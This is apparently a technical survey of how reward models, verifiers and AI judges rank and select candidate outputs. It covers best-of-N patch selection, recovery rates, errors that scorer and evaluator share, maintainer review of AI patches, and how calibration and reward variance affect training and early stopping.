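A result in Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, helps explain both patterns. Suppose every good candidate is better than every poor one by at least g. A scorer can reverse such a pair only if its errors on the two candidates add up to at least g, so one of the errors must be at least g/2. Large errors cannot be common if the mean squared error (MSE) is small, which gives

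share of pairs reversed ≤ 4 × (MSE on good candidates + MSE on poor candidates) / g²

If the MSE is 0.01 in both groups and the gap is 0.5, the scorer reverses at most 32 percent of the pairs. Cutting the MSE to 0.001 lowers the limit to 3.2 percent, but cutting it to 0.009 lowers it only to 29 percent. An improvement that small can easily matter less than which candidates the remaining errors fall on. If the gap is 0.2, an MSE of 0.01 doesn't guarantee any limit below 100 percent.

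A large fall in error tends to improve the ranking of clearly different candidates. The choice among models that are already good often depends on how they rank closely matched candidates near the top, and a slightly lower average error is weak evidence that a model ranks those better.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that training on ranking is provably better than training on squared error under certain conditions. Their proof compares upper limits on the mistakes each method can lead to. A method with a smaller upper limit won't necessarily make fewer mistakes, so the experiments are stronger evidence on this point.

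### Choosing a method for each problem

Maple, a program for symbolic mathematics, has 13 methods for finding integrals. Several may succeed on the same problem, with equivalent answers of very different lengths. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025) describes models trained to predict which method would give the shortest answer. As in best-of-N, the program makes one choice per problem, but it chooses before running the methods. The researchers could measure how good each choice was by running every method.

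They stopped predicting answer sizes partly because equal errors can lead to different choices. If the true sizes are 10 and 13, predictions of 14 and 13 have the same mean squared error as predictions of 6 and 13, but only the second pair leads to the right choice of method.

In their tests, models that predicted sizes chose better than models that classified each method as best or not, and models trained to rank did better still. The best ranking model picked an optimal method for almost 90 percent of 70,000 test problems. It picked one for 73 percent of 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite. Its choice was within 10 percent of the smallest size on 80 percent of those problems, about 17 percentage points more than Maple's existing procedure.

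The training objective may not explain the whole improvement, because the ranking approach used one model for all the methods, while the size predictions came from a separate model for each. When a method fails, its answer has no size, so Barket and colleagues had to fill in an average before training the size predictors. For the ranking model, they could leave out comparisons that involved a failed method. A developer who ranks programs by speed would have the same problem of missing values with programs that crash.

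### Choosing a policy without trying it

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as changes to a patient's treatment. When trials are risky, researchers can train several policies on past records and, without running them, estimate how well each would perform. They call this estimation off-policy evaluation and often use it to decide which policy to deploy.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses Spearman's correlation, absolute error and regret@k. Regret@k is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best one among the k policies with the highest estimates. The paper includes absolute error because it is standard in the field and because an error of zero would mean a perfect ranking. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns healthcare, leaves out squared error because the estimates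 only need to correlate well with true performance. *π2vec* (2023) uses correlation and regret@1 when the goal is to choose a policy, and absolute error when the goal is to estimate its value.

Regret@k suits a team that will test k finalists before making a final choice, but it leaves out all the finalists except the best. Suppose three finalists have true values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and no other policy is better than 0.9. Regret@3 is zero, yet two of the three trials would go badly. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for such evaluations, also reports the mean and worst values among the top k, which here are 0.37 and 0.1. These measures would also be useful to engineers who review the three highest-scoring software fixes, since each bad fix wastes their time.

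### Screening crystals

Materials scientists use learned models to screen hypothetical crystals for stability. The models predict how far a crystal's energy is from a stability threshold, and a lab or a slower simulation then checks the promising candidates. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), a benchmark for these models, shows how a fairly accurate model can still produce many false positives. If a crystal is slightly unstable, a small underestimate of its energy makes the model classify it as stable. The models made this mistake more often than the opposite one, possibly because their training data had an unusually high share of stable materials.

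The benchmark measures the practical benefit with a discovery acceleration factor, for which *CLOUD* (2025) gives the formula:

DAF = share of stable crystals among those selected / share of stable crystals in the whole dataset

A factor of 2 means that the selected crystals are twice as likely to be stable as randomly chosen ones. The weakest model in *Matbench Discovery* had a factor of 1.58 for all the crystals it classified as stable. The factor rose to 2.49 when the selection excluded the less stable end of the model's list, where false positives accumulate.

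Some of the false positives therefore come from using a threshold, not from a bad ranking. Raising every predicted energy by the same amount would remove many of them without changing the order. A lab that tests a fixed number of top-ranked crystals doesn't need this correction, but it still loses time on unstable crystals that the model ranks near the top.

### Searching for new designs

Engineers and biologists also use learned models to design things such as robot bodies and DNA sequences. They train a model on designs with known performance, then search for a new design with the highest predicted score. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested which metric best predicts the quality of the final design. They trained five kinds of model eight times each and computed the metrics on high-performing designs held out from training.

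Their ranking metric compares the model's top k designs with the true top k, and averages the overlap over all values of k. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the true quality of the best design found, where a positive number means that a better metric went with a better design:

| Task | Squared error | Ranking metric |
|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.24 | 0.50 |
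| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| DNA, length 8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| DNA, length 10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

The ranking metric did better on every task, but its correlation was still weak, averaging only 0.26. One likely reason is that the search usually changes a design step by step to raise the predicted score, rather than choosing from a fixed pool, and can end up far from any design on which the model was trained or tested. Lyu and colleagues found that ranking errors increased with distance from the training data. They argue that when the best designs are too far from that data, no method that relies only on existing data can avoid overestimates.

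A ranking loss on its own gave only modest gains. When Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with a ranking loss in a basic search method, the best design's score rose by about 2 to 4 percent on each task. On the Ant robot task, it rose from 0.273 to 0.280. Their full method reached 0.949, but it also built the training data differently and rescaled the model's outputs, so the loss alone doesn't explain the gain.

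### What carries over to language models

The distinction between large and small differences in error should apply to verifiers, which estimate a quantity with a fixed scale. It applies less directly to reward models, because their scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt that affects raw squared error but not selection. A researcher would first have to subtract each prompt's average score from its scores and rescale them.

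The correlations themselves do not carry over. Treatment ranking and crystal screening order one large population, as a filter orders a pooled dataset, whereas best-of-N compares responses only within a prompt. Recommenders are closer, because each user has a separate list, but Recall@50 gives full credit to an item in fiftieth place. AUQC puts even less emphasis on the top of the ranking, because it includes budgets large enough to treat nearly everyone. A language model scorer could do well on measures like these and still often put the wrong response first.

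Design search is more like training a language model against a reward model than like best-of-N. Design search and training can both move towards outputs that were very rare or absent when the scorer was tested, whereas best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely. The weak correlations in design search are therefore a poor guide to best-of-16, but they become more relevant as N grows.

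## How do the selected outputs fare on real outcomes?

Correlations can show which of several scorers selects best, but not how much any of them improves the final output. Measuring the improvement requires the three numbers used to calculate the recovery rate, all from the same candidate pools: the average quality of the candidates, the quality of the ones the scorer selects, and the quality of the best ones available. For right-or-wrong tasks, the third number is the share of pools that contain at least one right answer.

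A weak selection method can look strong if an evaluation omits how often the candidates include a right answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time. Sampling many answers and returning the most common one raises accuracy to about 43 percent. In the largest pools, however, 98 percent of the problems have a right answer among the candidates, so majority voting achieves less than a quarter of the possible gain. Some of those right answers are probably lucky guesses, which a careful verifier might reject.

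### Selecting software patches

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports all three numbers for two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from GitHub software projects, and an AI agent must write a patch (a set of code changes) that passes tests it can't see. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 command-line tasks. On both benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared candidates in pairs, and the program submitted the overall winner.

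| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average | Selected | Best available | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

On SWE-bench Verified, choosing patches with the verifier solved about 10 more issues than choosing at random would have, but it missed 31 for which the pool contained a passing patch. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was about three tasks. The method recovered a quarter of the possible gain on SWE-bench Verified and three eighths on Terminal-Bench, so the paper's description of this as a large portion is generous.

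When the candidates come from different models, the best single model's score is a fourth number that matters, because a team could use that model for every task. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solves 76.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and selecting among three models' patches solved only seven more issues. A difference that small could be due to chance if selection solved some issues that Opus missed and failed some that Opus solved.

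On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated health records, the same method raised accuracy from 70.2 to 73.3 percent. The paper's abstract also reports 87.4 percent on RoboRewardBench, but that figure is pairwise accuracy on robot videos, and the test did not put any selected output to use.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *SWE-World*. They trained a language model to predict the results of a patch's tests without running them. Their agent solved 55.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. They then had the agent make eight attempts per issue, scored each patch three times with the trained model, and submitted the one with the highest average score. This raised the solve rate to 68.2 percent, measured by running the real tests.

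Two earlier verifiers did less well than Sun and colleagues' scorer when choosing among eight attempts, reaching 59.4 and 59.6 percent. They read the record of the agent's work and output a probability that it succeeded. The first verifier's results levelled off after about five attempts, and the second's fluctuated after three. Sun and colleagues attribute their scorer's advantage to its writing a test report before giving a verdict.

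The scorer's input also included the reference patch, which is the human solution to the issue, and the hidden tests. A developer with an unsolved bug would have neither. The scorer still had to work out whether a different patch would pass, and it judged only about 75 percent of single patches correctly. But the 13-point gain shows what a scorer can do when it has the solution and the tests. Such a scorer may suit the filtering of training data, but the gains of about 4.5 points are a better guide to selection in practice.

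Selection has helped weaker agents more. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6 to 32.0 percent with a verifier trained on the agent's past attempts. An agent that fails most issues has more room to improve, so percentage-point gains are hard to compare between agents.

### A formula for imperfect verifiers

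Iyengar derives a formula that shows why the gap between the selected and the best available can widen as a pool grows. Suppose a language model is right with probability p, and a verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. It then accepts v = tp + f(1 − p) of all answers. If the program picks at random among the accepted answers, and fails when there are none, its chance of success with N candidates is

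(tp/v) × (1 − (1 − v)^N)

The success rate is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Adding candidates raises only that chance, so the success rate can never exceed the precision.

For the earlier example of a model that is right 20 percent of the time and a verifier that judges 90 percent of answers correctly, the formula gives:

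| Candidates | Pool contains a right answer | Program returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% |

With few candidates the verifier costs little, because wrong answers have few chances to get through. With 64 it costs 31 points.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so it has to be averaged over problems of different difficulty. If every MATH problem were equally hard for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten attempts would produce a correct answer to 96 percent of them. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

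False acceptances do the most harm on hard problems. If a model is right 1 percent of the time and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. Bae (2026) found a similar effect in *Give Up to Get More*, which divides a budget of attempts among many problems. On the hardest set, the share of problems solved rose from 14 to 27 percent when the budget favoured problems that a related model had often solved before. Gains of this kind remained with a verifier that rejected 20 percent of right answers, but almost disappeared with one that accepted 5 percent of wrong ones. Most of the learned reward models that Bae tested on hard problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

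For a program that returns the highest-scoring candidate, the limit is the share of right answers at the very top of the scores, as in Dorner and colleagues' analysis, and it can be higher or lower than the precision. Iyengar compared submitting the highest-scoring patch with rejecting patches below a threshold, using 492 SWE-bench issues with 22 attempts each. With one attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the program had nothing to submit in place of the good patches it rejected. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold tested.

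The choice of scorer can matter more than the number of candidates. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports best-of-N results for many scorers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With 128 candidates, accuracy ranged from 31.0 to 79.0 percent depending on the scorer. Going from 32 to 128 candidates raised accuracy from 73.8 to 79.0 percent with the paper's own scorer, but lowered it from 38.8 to 33.8 percent with EurusPRM-Stage1. The results table gives only the accuracy of the selected answers, so it doesn't show whether the worst scorers did worse than a random choice.

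A scorer can also do well on one kind of task and poorly on another. In Iyengar's comparison, a score that combines many weak verifiers selected correct answers to 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 percent for AI judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it selected correct answers to about 43 percent, fewer than a single call to a judge.

### How much each kind of outcome proves

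All these results use checked answers or tests. Other studies use weaker or stronger evidence.

Another model's score is the weakest evidence that the selected outputs are good, because a researcher can't tell whether the two models agree for good reasons. An AI judge can follow written criteria and explain its verdict, which makes its mistakes easier to find, but the verdict still comes from a model. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites evidence that such judges disagree with one another, favour their own outputs and reward style.

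Hidden tests are stronger evidence because their results don't depend on anyone's taste, but they can still reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test in the original SWE-bench that required a patch to produce a warning with exact wording. The issue never mentioned the warning, and the developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had professional developers screen the benchmark for such problems.

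Tests also pass some wrong programs, and they do so more often when a better model wrote the programs. Iyengar checked 17 models' solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against a more thorough set of tests. The original tests had passed 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong solutions and 31 percent of GPT-4o's, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A test suite that was good enough for last year's models may therefore overstate how well a scorer selects among programs written by this year's models.

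Human votes measure what people prefer, so they are better evidence than tests for judging a poem but worse for judging a program. Appearance can also influence voters. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals written by language models. When two models had similar overall ratings, the longer proposal won 52.8 to 58.7 percent of the comparisons, depending on the criterion. People also need to vote on the selected outputs themselves. Frick and colleagues instead collected votes on language models trained with each reward model.

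Results in use, such as whether a project accepts a patch and keeps it, come closest to true quality.

### Errors that the scorer and the evaluator share

The weaker kinds of evidence also overstate the gain from selection when the scorer and the evaluator make the same mistakes. For example, if both overrate confident answers, the scorer selects those answers and the evaluator scores them too highly. Two models are more likely to share such errors if they come from the same family or were trained on the same data.

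A simple model gives the size of the inflation. Let the score be q + c + e₁ and the evaluator's label be q + c + e₂, where q is true quality, c is the shared error, and e₁ and e₂ are separate errors. If all four are independent and Gaussian, selecting on the score raises q and c in proportion to their variances, so

measured gain / true gain = 1 + (variance of c) / (variance of q)

If the shared error has half the variance of true quality, a real gain of 10 points looks like 15, and this ratio is the same for every N. With heavy-tailed shared errors, true quality may even fall in large pools while the evaluator's scores keep rising.

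Iyengar measured how often AI judges share errors, using eight judges and 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 51 percent of the wrong answers. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with no more than about 15 percent if the judges had erred independently. A wrong answer that one judge accepts is therefore likely to be accepted by another, so a team that selects answers with one judge and evaluates them with another would count many wrong answers as correct.

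On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one hardly changed the success rate. It raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer errors, nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Iyengar used checked answers as the labels in both cases, so the experiment shows that the judges share errors but doesn't measure how much those errors would inflate a reported gain.

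Tests can also be a source of error shared by the scorer and the benchmark. The scorer in *SWE-World* is given the same tests that later determine whether the patch it selected is counted as correct. If a test requires an arbitrary wording, the scorer can rank a patch higher because it happens to use that wording, and the benchmark will count the patch as a success.

A bias toward a related model's outputs does less damage when tests determine whether an output succeeds. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among patches that included one from Gemini 3 Flash. If it favoured that patch unfairly, its choices would have solved fewer issues, and the reported gain would be too low.

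### Whether maintainers accept the patches

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified issues (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

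Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns 34 percent approval into 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

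Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, but the agents had no chance to. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

When two candidates both pass the tests, SWE-bench scores them equally, so a scorer gets no credit for choosing the one that a maintainer would accept. METR found that GPT-5's patches had much worse code quality than those of Anthropic's models, which suggests this choice can matter when the candidates come from several models. Test results may therefore understate the value of a scorer that ranks clean code highly, or overstate the value of one that ranks long, elaborate patches highly.

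Records from real projects cover far more patches, but they are harder to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes by five coding agents and found that projects had accepted many of them but closed or left open a substantial share. Rejection often has little to do with quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the discussions of 306 rejected fixes and found that the largest group had lost relevance, and that 17.3 percent of all the fixes had been inactive for too long. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers left no comment when they closed most of the requests they had marked as low-quality AI work, and that they closed some just because they looked AI-written.

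Acceptance does not prove quality either. Projects accepted 73.5 percent of the AI-written changes studied in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), although many of these introduced problems that an automatic code checker could detect. A team that uses acceptance as its outcome would do better to have maintainers review every patch, as METR did, than to rely on which patches projects merged.

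### Whether highly ranked research ideas succeed

Research ideas are a harder test because a proposal can read well and still fail. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing who had come up with each idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that 24 of the ideas came from an AI system and 19 from human experts, that each took about 100 hours to carry out, and that 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews.

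Reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ideas before anyone had carried out either. Afterwards, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on every measure, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The AI system had generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by a language model. The study follows a learned ranker's selections through to a real result, which is rare. One possible reason for the fall is that both the ranker and the first reviewers favoured ideas that sounded good on paper. But nobody carried out the ideas that the system ranked low, so the study can't show whether the ranking helped.

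*HindSight* (2026) used an outcome that is easier to measure, namely how well an idea matched research that others later published. An AI judge's ratings of feasibility had a Spearman correlation of 0.25 with this measure, but its ratings of novelty and impact had correlations of −0.29 and −0.22. Ranking ideas by novelty would therefore have tended to favour those that matched later work less well. The negative correlations are partly due to the measure, since an original idea that nobody else pursued would score badly.

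### The missing experiment

None of these studies provides all three numbers for an outcome beyond tests. METR's agents submitted one patch per issue, so no scorer chose among candidates. The study of research ideas had no unselected AI ideas for comparison. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), verifiers that reward objective research results, and not just plausibility, are largely unexplored.

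This experiment is practical for software. To measure the gain over a random choice, maintainers could review the selected patch and one random patch from each pool without knowing which was which. With 150 issues, that would take at most 300 reviews, about as many as METR collected. Finding the best available patch in pools of eight could take up to 1,200 reviews. Discarding patches that fail the tests could reduce that number and would probably lose few valid ones, because METR found only one issue out of 27 for which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

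## When is correct ranking not enough?

A verifier that ranks every software patch correctly can still do badly at other jobs a team may want it for, such as training the coding agent, deciding when to stop making new attempts, or withholding a patch that will probably fail. These jobs use the sizes of the scores, not just their order.

### Reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes each one more or less likely. The push on a response is proportional to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score. These are the advantages for four responses with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, before and after three changes that keep their order:

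| Scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.275 | −0.125 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| Lowered by 5 | +0.275 | −0.125 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| Multiplied by 10 | +2.75 | −1.25 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Cubed | +0.217 | −0.099 | −0.001 | −0.118 |

Best-of-N returns A whether the scores are lowered by a constant, multiplied by ten, or cubed. Lowering them doesn't affect training either, because the average falls by the same amount. Multiplying by ten makes each score's distance from the average ten times larger, though some training methods undo this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Cubing puts C, the second-best response, below the average, so training slightly discourages it instead of encouraging it, and no such rescaling can undo this.

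Training can also be very slow if the scores barely differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. They prove that the time needed to raise average true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

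1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. This holds however accurate the reward model is. Training can take arbitrarily long even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it gives nearly the same score to every response the language model is likely to write. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrong can still make training fast if it scores one good response much higher than all the others. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

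To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used another reward model's scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and other responses. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them:

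| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores raised true quality significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Early in training, one of these models worked better than the true scores. With longer training, though, quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes began to fall.

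After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the researchers had built one reward model to be perfectly accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Variance alone can also mislead. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but true quality didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

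Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but is not an easy remedy. When the variance is low, random sampling noise can dominate the updates, and scaling the scores amplifies that noise too. In preliminary tests, scaling did not change the pattern of results.

Training can be slow even with the true scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example in which the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. How strongly training pushes up a response depends on both its score and how likely the language model is to write it. If the mediocre response starts with a probability of 10 percent and the best with 0.1 percent, the initial push on the mediocre one is about 89 times as strong. The model then learns to write mostly the mediocre response, and progress stalls. Lowering that response's score to −1 lets training move directly to the best one.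 But it would harm best-of-N, which could no longer pick out the mediocre response when the best one is missing from the pool.

The same problem can arise when developers give partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving a point only for meeting both could teach it both. The two schemes usually worked equally well when the constraints were similarly easy at the start of training.

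### Two verifiers that selected equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) also reports two verifiers that were about equally useful for selection but gave very different results in training. The verifiers read the record of a coding agent's work and output a probability that its patch resolves the issue. On SWE-bench Verified, best-of-N selection raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points with verifier A and by 4.5 with verifier B. But A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error was about a third of B's. An agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

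Best-of-N depends only on which candidate scores highest in each pool, whereas training uses every score. Verifier B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failures. These errors don't harm selection if another successful attempt scores highest, but they still push training in the wrong direction.

This comparison involves only two early, small-scale verifiers, so it can't show that poor calibration caused the collapse. Both learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's training data had two successes for every failure and came from several sources, while B's had four failures for every success and came from one source. B also had a lower AUC, so it was worse at ordering attempts. The researchers calculated AUC and ECE over attempts at all 500 issues together, although their training method compares attempts at the same issue.

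Calibration doesn't guarantee that a verifier gives the correct training update on average, although Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that it does. A verifier that scores every attempt at the agent's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built two AI judges on the same 27-billion-parameter model and used each to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. The judges differed in how they obtained probabilities from the model. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) on the responses generated during training were 0.074 and 0.141. The models trained with them solved 76.8 and 75.5 percent of the MATH-500 problems, respectively, compared with 72.2 percent before training. The 1.3-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so roughly halving the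 calibration error had no clear benefit.

One reason may be that in 57 percent of the groups, the eight responses were all right or all wrong, which left little to learn from their scores. Another may be that the less calibrated judge mostly scored answers too low. If it lowers all the scores in a group equally, subtracting the group's average removes the error. The researchers trained one language model with each judge. They work for the company that built the better-calibrated judge.

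Shum and colleagues used about 100,000 attempts for their final model, also called SWE-RM. When the model picked one of 32 patches per issue, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 51.6 to 62.0 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0 to 74.6 percent for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

In training, the researchers added its score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests. A patch that passed the tests received 1 plus the score, and a finished patch that failed received only the score, so no failing patch could outrank a passing one. An agent trained this way solved 54.8 percent of the issues at the first attempt, compared with 51.8 percent for one trained on test results alone. An agent trained on the score alone improved faster at first but had weaker results later.

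Another agent was trained with a verifier that selected candidates about as well but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. That agent solved 15 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, half as many as the agent trained on test results.

Calibration mattered much less for selection. Shum and colleagues trained five verifiers on different proportions of successes and failures. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's patches, the verifiers' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, but best-of-32 success stayed between 69.4 and 71.8 percent. The verifier with the highest success rate had an ECE of 0.299.

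### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Suppose a program shows an answer only if a verifier gives it a score of at least 0.8, because the team wants at least 80 percent of the answers it shows to be right. If the verifier's scores are all 0.3 too high, the program will also show answers with only a 50 percent chance of being right, even though the ranking is perfect.

With some labelled answers, the team can correct the scores. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, in

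corrected score = σ(a × log(s/(1 − s)) + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If a is 1 and b is −1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.77 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.36. A positive a never changes the order, so the correction has no effect on best-of-N, but it changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. The team could instead keep the original scores and move the threshold.

Neither remedy works if the same score means different things for different prompts. Reward models have this problem because their scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and verifiers can have the same problem. When Agnihotri and Kapoor converted the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B directly into probabilities, the model predicted 90 percent correct where the true rate was 47 percent. Of the answers that their own judge initially scored above 0.9, 87 percent were right in mathematics but only 74 percent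 in programming.

The judge's scores were also poorly calibrated on hard problems. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B usually failed, the judge still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its average score was 0.28 although only 17 percent of the answers were right. A threshold of 0.5 would have accepted 65 percent of the right answers and 9 to 10 percent of the wrong ones, so just under 60 percent of the accepted answers would have been right. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

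### Deciding when to stop sampling

A threshold can also save computation. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses the same scorer of coding attempts in two ways. Best-of-8 selection had a success rate of 73.8 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice. In early stopping, the program makes up to eight attempts and stops at the first one that scores above a threshold.

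Suppose an agent succeeds 20 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.8, and the program submits the highest-scoring attempt if none passes. Three verifiers all score every success above every failure:

| Score for a success | Score for a failure | Average attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 8 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 20% |

Best-of-8 would succeed 83 percent of the time with any of the scorers. With early stopping, scores that are too low waste attempts, and scores that are too high make the program accept the first candidate, whatever its quality.

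Kim and colleagues use one verifier to decide both when to stop and which answer to return. A language model works on 64 solutions in parallel. Whenever it writes "Wait" in one of them, the program makes it give an interim answer, which the verifier scores using all the answers so far. Once any score reaches the threshold, the program stops all 64 solutions and returns the answer with that score. On the MATH problems, this verifier matched the best accuracy of verifiers that read one solution at a time and used less than half as many tokens. It also gave the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens on three of the other four sets of problems.

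The paper credits better calibration, but this result mainly shows better ranking. Each verifier's trade-off curve comes from trying thresholds from 0 to 1. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores would change the threshold at each point but leave the curve the same. The new verifier did rank interim answers to AIME problems better, with an AUC of 0.953 with 16 parallel solutions, compared with 0.906 for a version that read one solution at a time. Since the same threshold applies to every problem, the verifier has to correctly rank answers to different problems and from different moments, not just the final answers to one problem.

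Calibration matters when a team has no labelled answers for choosing the threshold, or when the program reports how likely its answer is to be right. Best-of-N favours answers the verifier overrates, so a verifier calibrated on all answers may be overconfident about the ones it selects. Kim and colleagues measured calibration separately on the selected answers and found that their verifier was better calibrated on its choices than the single-solution verifiers were on theirs.

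A program can also use a score to set the number of samples in advance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For p = 0.5, that is 5 attempts. If p is really 0.1, five attempts give only a 41 percent chance, and the program needs 29. This kind of mistake is likely because process verifiers often overestimate the chance of success, according to Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*.

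Even calibrated scores can be wrong for individual problems. Among problems with a score of 0.5, the true chance of success may be 0.9 for some and 0.1 for others. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) therefore trains the verifier to predict several quantiles of that chance, so the program can use a cautious estimate. Ma and colleagues estimate quantiles with a different method, which substantially improved calibration for verifiers that already ranked well and generally improved best-of-N with adaptive budgets.

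### Drawing data in proportion to a score

Developers sometimes select training data by sampling at random in a way that favours high-scoring items, which keeps the selection more varied than taking only the top ones. In *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) use a language model to rate each item against several rules. They average the ratings into a score v between 0 and 1, then draw items with probability proportional to exp(v).

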